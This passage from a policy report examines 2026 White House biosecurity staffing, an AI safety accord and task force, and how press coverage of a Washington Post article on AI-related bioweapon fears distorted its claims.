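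On November 30 the administration named Brenner acting commissioner of the FDA, less than five months after she took over OPPR. An Associated Press report published by ABC News, *Trump administration names RFK Jr. ally to lead FDA on temporary basis* (2026), described her career but did not mention the pandemic office or who would run it. Acting agency heads can typically serve for 210 days.

By early December it was unclear whether OPPR had a working director. Brenner might keep both jobs, but her work at the FDA, which regulates the country's drugs, vaccines and much of its food, would leave her little time for OPPR. If she left OPPR and nobody else had joined, the office would be empty again.

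### The AI accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The administration was more active on AI companies' safety procedures. Trump and the leaders of some of the largest companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for AI) on September 29, according to *What's In A Name?* (2026) by the law firm Arnold & Porter. The voluntary accord calls on companies to strengthen their internal controls on several risks, including biosecurity, through monitoring, independent assessments and board oversight. Panjabi objected that it leaves companies largely free to decide what form the safeguards take and when a danger is serious enough to act on.

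On October 4 Trump announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026). Clayton's office had broken up its own center for biological threats the year before. Geller reported that the government's main civilian cybersecurity agency was absent from the project (*White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, 2026). Organizers who left that agency out of an AI security effort may not have given biologists a large role either.

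It is unclear whether the task force has taken on biology directly, but it may do so indirectly through the accord. The White House said on December 3 that six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. Because the accord covers biosecurity, those standards could require companies to test whether their models help people make pathogens. They could also deal mainly with hacking and mention biology only in general terms.

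Panjabi wanted the government to decide in advance which developments should make it act. He described how this worked in 2023, when H5N1 bird flu infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village. The national security adviser asked whether to tell Biden immediately. Panjabi advised waiting, because officials had already agreed to treat sustained spread between people as the danger sign. His team and health officials checked data from nearby emergency rooms and found no unusual increase.

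For AI, he proposed watching for three developments:

- Someone without advanced training uses AI to solve laboratory problems that used to require an expert.
- Someone orders a dangerous AI-generated sequence from a DNA company or runs it through an automated laboratory.
- AI substantially reduces the hands-on experience needed for dangerous work.

He paired each with a response, such as independent testing of models before release or wider screening of DNA orders. The screening policy that the White House issued in November would make the second easier to spot, at least among suppliers to federally funded laboratories. The first and third require someone to keep comparing what AI companies report with what people can do in a laboratory, and to tell the president when the findings change. Panjabi and his team at the NSC had the equivalent job for bird flu in 2023.

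## How the press described the turnaround

The idea that the White House had changed course on biosecurity spread largely through one article, which The Washington Post published on August 17, 2026, and The Philadelphia Inquirer carried the same day. The Post reported that the White House was working to strengthen safeguards against biological attacks after staff cuts early in Trump's second term had depleted its expertise. There was strong evidence for the cuts but much less that anyone was rebuilding the lost staff. The headline was still about rebuilding, and some outlets that repeated the story made the change sound even bigger.

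### Where the Post got its information

Most of what the Post reported about White House staffing came from former officials who would not let it print their names:

| What the Post reported | Source |
|---|---|
| As many as 30 people worked on biological security under Biden | Three former officials |
| The team shrank rapidly under Trump | The same three and a fourth |
| At times nobody worked solely on biosecurity | Three former officials |
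| The NSC closed its health security unit | Two former officials |
| OpenAI recently briefed the White House and other agencies | One person familiar with the meetings |
| The new rules on DNA orders were a year late | Trump's own order, which set the deadline |
| Biodefense spending peaked in 2024 and then fell slightly | An analysis by the Council on Strategic Risks |
| The cuts left the country less well prepared | Paul Friedrichs, by name |

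One of the first three officials had worked only for Biden, so that person could describe the old team firsthand but would have had to hear about the later losses from someone else. The other two and the fourth official had worked for both Biden and Trump, though the Post did not specify which of Trump's terms. Their fear of professional retaliation was reasonable, since Trump had dismissed several senior NSC officials in 2025 after an activist accused them of disloyalty.

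Other reporters had already found much the same thing. Katherine Eban's article in STAT appeared more than a year before the Post's. *Federal Infrastructure Devoid of Pandemic Preparedness as We Choke Our Basic Research*, a newsletter post by hogvet51, reproduces her summary of it, which said that the pandemic office had "zero staff" and the NSC's biosecurity directorate had one part-timer. In July 2026 NOTUS spoke to five former health officials and quoted Bryon Cohen, a former adviser to the pandemic office, by name. Some of the unnamed people in these articles may be the same, so the accounts are not completely independent, but together they make the staff losses very hard to doubt. The figure of 30 is less certain because it comes only from the Post's three sources.

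The experts the Post named said little about staffing. David Relman, who had advised the pandemic office in 2024, said he was "getting very frustrated" and that "we have a massive collective-action problem in front of us," but he did not mention the cuts in either remark. Crystal Grant of the Council on Strategic Risks discussed how soon the worst dangers might arrive.

Only Friedrichs, who had run the pandemic office under Biden, directly criticized the cuts. He said they had "unquestionably" left the country less prepared, and he worried that the government would squander a chance to cure serious diseases. He knew the office better than almost anyone, but he was judging what his successors had done to it. "Unquestionably" is too strong, because no one can test how the old team would have handled the outbreaks of 2026.

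The Post gave no source for its statement that the White House "removed all the staff" from the pandemic office. The office ended up empty, but more than half of its staff were already leaving when Biden's term ended, and Trump's White House did not replace them. The Post also mentioned the breakup of the Homeland Security office for weapons of mass destruction without saying that Congress had approved it, so someone who read only this article could easily think the White House had acted alone.

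### The White House's reply

In an emailed reply to the Post, a White House official, also unnamed, called Biden's policy on screening DNA orders inadequate and technically limited, and said the administration was working to strengthen it. The official said policy work had been going on for more than a year and gave the 2025 AI Action Plan as an example.

The Post had also asked about the staffing changes, but the official did not address those questions. The omission is weak evidence that the former officials were right, because press offices ignore questions for many reasons. It is still a little strange, since the White House had answered other reporters' questions about staffing. In 2025 it told STAT that the biosecurity work had moved to the Homeland Security Council. In July 2026 it told NOTUS that three White House councils were sharing the work and that Sara Brenner was leading the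 pandemic office. The official could have named Brenner to show that the White House was hiring again, but the Post quoted no such statement.

The reply proved fairly accurate on policy. Eleven weeks later, the White House issued new screening rules that, unlike Biden's, require outside testing.

### The Post's partnership with OpenAI

The Post disclosed in its account of the 2025 meeting between OpenAI and government experts that it has a content partnership with the company, but did not describe the terms.

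The disclosure is relevant because OpenAI was an important source for the article's account of renewed government interest. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Post that the administration had "increasingly prioritized this important issue." This was the most favorable comment about the administration's efforts that the Post quoted from anyone outside the White House. OpenAI also hoped to give officials a version of its model for biological defense, so it had a reason to stay on good terms with them.

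There is no sign that the partnership softened the article. The Post named OpenAI's GPT 5.6 among the models whose growing skill in biology had raised fears of a new weapon or pandemic.

### The word "rebuild"

The headline was "Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise," but the word "rebuild" does not appear again in the version The Philadelphia Inquirer carried. The Post wrote instead that the White House was "working to strengthen safeguards," a weaker claim that better described its findings. It had evidence of policy work, briefings from OpenAI, a new initiative that Politico had reported, and Pentagon research on antibodies, none of which put specialists back in the White House.

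The exception was the pandemic office, which the Post said "was resurrected" during the Ebola outbreak. The Post did not mention how many people worked there. A month earlier, NOTUS had reported that the office had a staff of one, under the headline "The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely." A former White House official told NOTUS that nobody could run the office "as an army of one," and Cohen said that Brenner and Rachel Idowu, the new specialist at the NSC, "deserve a full staff."

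The words "aims to" make the Post's headline easier to defend, because an aim can exist before any results. But the only aim the White House official stated was a better screening policy.

A photo caption in the Inquirer was further from the evidence. It said federal research on defense against bioweapons had increased after COVID-19 and that the administration had "cut back sharply on that effort until now," implying that the cuts had stopped. The article below it reported that total spending across several departments had declined only slightly and that the administration wanted to cut more.

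### How the story changed as others repeated it

Within about a day, other sites were summarizing the Post's article. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats* was a fairly close summary. The Daily Beast's *Trump's Embarrassing Bioweapon Reversal Exposed* was much more hostile to Trump. *США усиливают биобезопасность из-за риска применения ИИ для создания патогенов* (Darth Sahara, 2026), on the Russian technology site iXBT, took part of the story from The Jerusalem Post, so its readers got that part thirdhand. AInauten News, an aggregator, reduced the story to a few questions and answers.

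| Subject | In the Post | In a later account |
|---|---|---|
| Size of Biden's team | "as many as 30" | "some 30" (The Jerusalem Post) |
| What happened to the pandemic office | The White House "removed all the staff" | The administration "shut down" the office (The Jerusalem Post) |
| How the staff left | "cuts and reorganizations" | Researchers were "fired" (The Daily Beast) |
| The unit that closed | Part of the National Security Council | Part of the National Security Agency (The Daily Beast) |
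| OpenAI's meetings with the White House | Briefings on biological risks | Talks about how to "repair some of the damage" (The Daily Beast) |
| Staffing questions | The White House official did not address them | The official said Biden's policy did not address them (The Jerusalem Post) |
| What the White House said it would do | Strengthen the screening policy | "rebuild those defensive structures" (AInauten News) |

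The Daily Beast probably made the most misleading change when it described fired researchers. The White House had lost coordinators, many of whom went back to their home agencies. The word "researchers" could lead readers to picture laboratory scientists losing their jobs and to assume that research had stopped.

The National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, is separate from the National Security Council (NSC), the president's security staff. Confusing the two, apparently a simple slip, would lead anyone trying to find out what happened to the unit to look in the wrong place. The Daily Beast also ran a photo caption about the workforce cuts under Elon Musk's DOGE initiative, but the Post had not connected DOGE to the White House biosecurity team, and the known NSC cuts came from the White House's own staffing reviews.

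Only Congress can abolish the pandemic office, so The Jerusalem Post's phrase "shut down" could wrongly suggest that the office no longer existed. The paper also wrote that the administration closed the pandemic office and the NSC unit "in addition to" cutting the team of 30. This wording probably counts the same people twice, since many of the 30 must have worked in those two offices.

The Jerusalem Post also credited the Post with reporting that experts thought reopening the pandemic office was "not enough." The Post did not report this, but the claim was well founded, because NOTUS had quoted a former official who said almost exactly the same thing.

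The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) keeps a database of news about AI causing harm. *US Biosecurity Team Cuts Heighten AI-Driven Bioweapon Risks* (2026), its entry on the Post's report, classifies the report as an "AI Hazard," meaning something that could plausibly lead to harm but has not yet done so. Software wrote the summary and the reasons for the label, and the OECD warns on the page that the information should not be treated as its official view. Citing the entry as an OECD finding that the cuts had raised the risk of an attack would be a mistake.

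### Who did their own reporting

None of these follow-ups added a new source on the staff cuts. The Daily Beast asked the White House for comment but printed only what the official had told the Post, and it left out the official's criticism of Biden's policy, the most substantial part of the reply. Because all five articles depend on the same three or four former officials, they are no stronger as evidence than the Post's article alone.

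Other major outlets had independently reported parts of the story before August 17. STAT described the collapse of the NSC directorate, Bloomberg reported Brenner's appointment, and Politico was first to report the August initiative. NOTUS came closest to covering the whole subject, but it focused mainly on outbreaks and did not discuss AI.

In an Axios article four days after the Post's, Owens interviewed a RAND study's lead author about ways to prevent AI-assisted attacks. The article was original reporting on the danger but did not mention the White House staff. The Atlantic Council responded on September 2 with a commentary on the staffing that contained no new reporting.

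### Coverage from the right

A direct rebuttal of the Post from a conservative outlet is hard to find. Conservative writers covered biosecurity but worried about different failures.

Robert O'Brien, Trump's former national security adviser, had already defended the administration's record in The National Interest. He judged biodefense mainly by the Strategic National Stockpile. He accused the Biden administration of planning to reduce or end purchases of some drugs against biological weapons, and praised Trump's team for buying an anthrax antitoxin that Biden's officials had intended to drop. He also cited an August 2025 order on supply chains for emergency medical products. He did not discuss how many people worked on biosecurity at the White House.

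O'Brien and the Post could both be right, because a government can buy more antitoxin while losing the staff who coordinate its departments. He also conceded that stockpile levels were "still dangerously low" and wanted the administration to request more money for 2027. The administration requested about 10 percent less than the 2026 budget for the agency that runs the stockpile. O'Brien was not a neutral judge, since he sits on Trump's Intelligence Advisory Board and runs a firm that advises companies on government policy.

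The Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative news organization, reported that HHS had eliminated an office handling biosecurity at ASPR, the department's preparedness arm, citing a former official. It was concerned that the cut gave more influence to the office of Lyric Jorgenson at the National Institutes of Health, who had led the drafting of Biden's policy on gain-of-function research and was now working on Trump's. The Post's sources thought the government had lost too many experts, while the Daily Caller report suggested that Jorgenson, who remained, was the wrong person for the job.

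In October, Cathell (2026) reported in the Washington Examiner article *US government sold off old lab equipment despite biosecurity risk* that federal agencies had sold used or surplus equipment considered a high-risk export because it could be used in biological warfare. These sales are a biosecurity problem in the narrow sense, separate from the problem of White House staffing.

### Was it a reversal?

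The Daily Beast called the turnaround a "reversal," a word the Post did not use. Whether that word is accurate depends on which part of the government's work it describes.

The word "turnaround" best fits the administration's attitude to AI oversight. The Post reported that officials had embraced a kind of government oversight they "had once spurned," after new models proved good at hacking. That was a real change of mind, although the oversight was still voluntary and biology did not prompt the change.

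The word is mostly wrong for written policy on biological research. In May 2025 the White House was already promoting its order on gain-of-function research as a way to maintain "readiness against biological threats." The order also required officials to replace the DNA screening rules. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security pointed out that it renewed a requirement, tied to federal funding, from the Biden AI order that Trump had revoked. If the administration reversed itself on screening, it did so in May 2025, fifteen weeks after the revocation and more than a year before the Post's article.

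The work continued publicly with the AI Action Plan of July 2025, which called for enforceable screening. The center said this had been one of its main recommendations. On July 28, 2026, HHS's *Trump Administration Releases New Government-Wide Policy to End Dangerous High-Risk Research* presented the new research policy as the fulfillment of Trump's 2025 order. Nextgov reported that the policy also called for monitoring the dangers of AI. The Post mentioned the policy only near the end of its article, as something that might impede legitimate science. Readers could easily have missed that the administration had issued a major biosecurity policy three weeks earlier.

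The official was therefore right that policy work had gone on for over a year. But the screening rules were by then a year overdue, and the former officials could still be right in their complaint that too few people were doing the work.

"Reversal" is least accurate for staffing. The White House made two appointments because of Ebola and other outbreaks, after the loss of as many as 30 staff. That is a small step back toward the old arrangement. The word would have been fair if the White House had restored a permanent team of even ten or fifteen.

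The change was also less unusual than the word "turnaround" implies. In a report on a March 2026 workshop, CGSR (2026), a research center at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, described a "boom-and-bust cycle" of high-level White House interest in leading on biosecurity, spanning nearly 30 years and six administrations. Trump's first administration closed the NSC's biological unit in 2018, and Biden reopened it in 2021.
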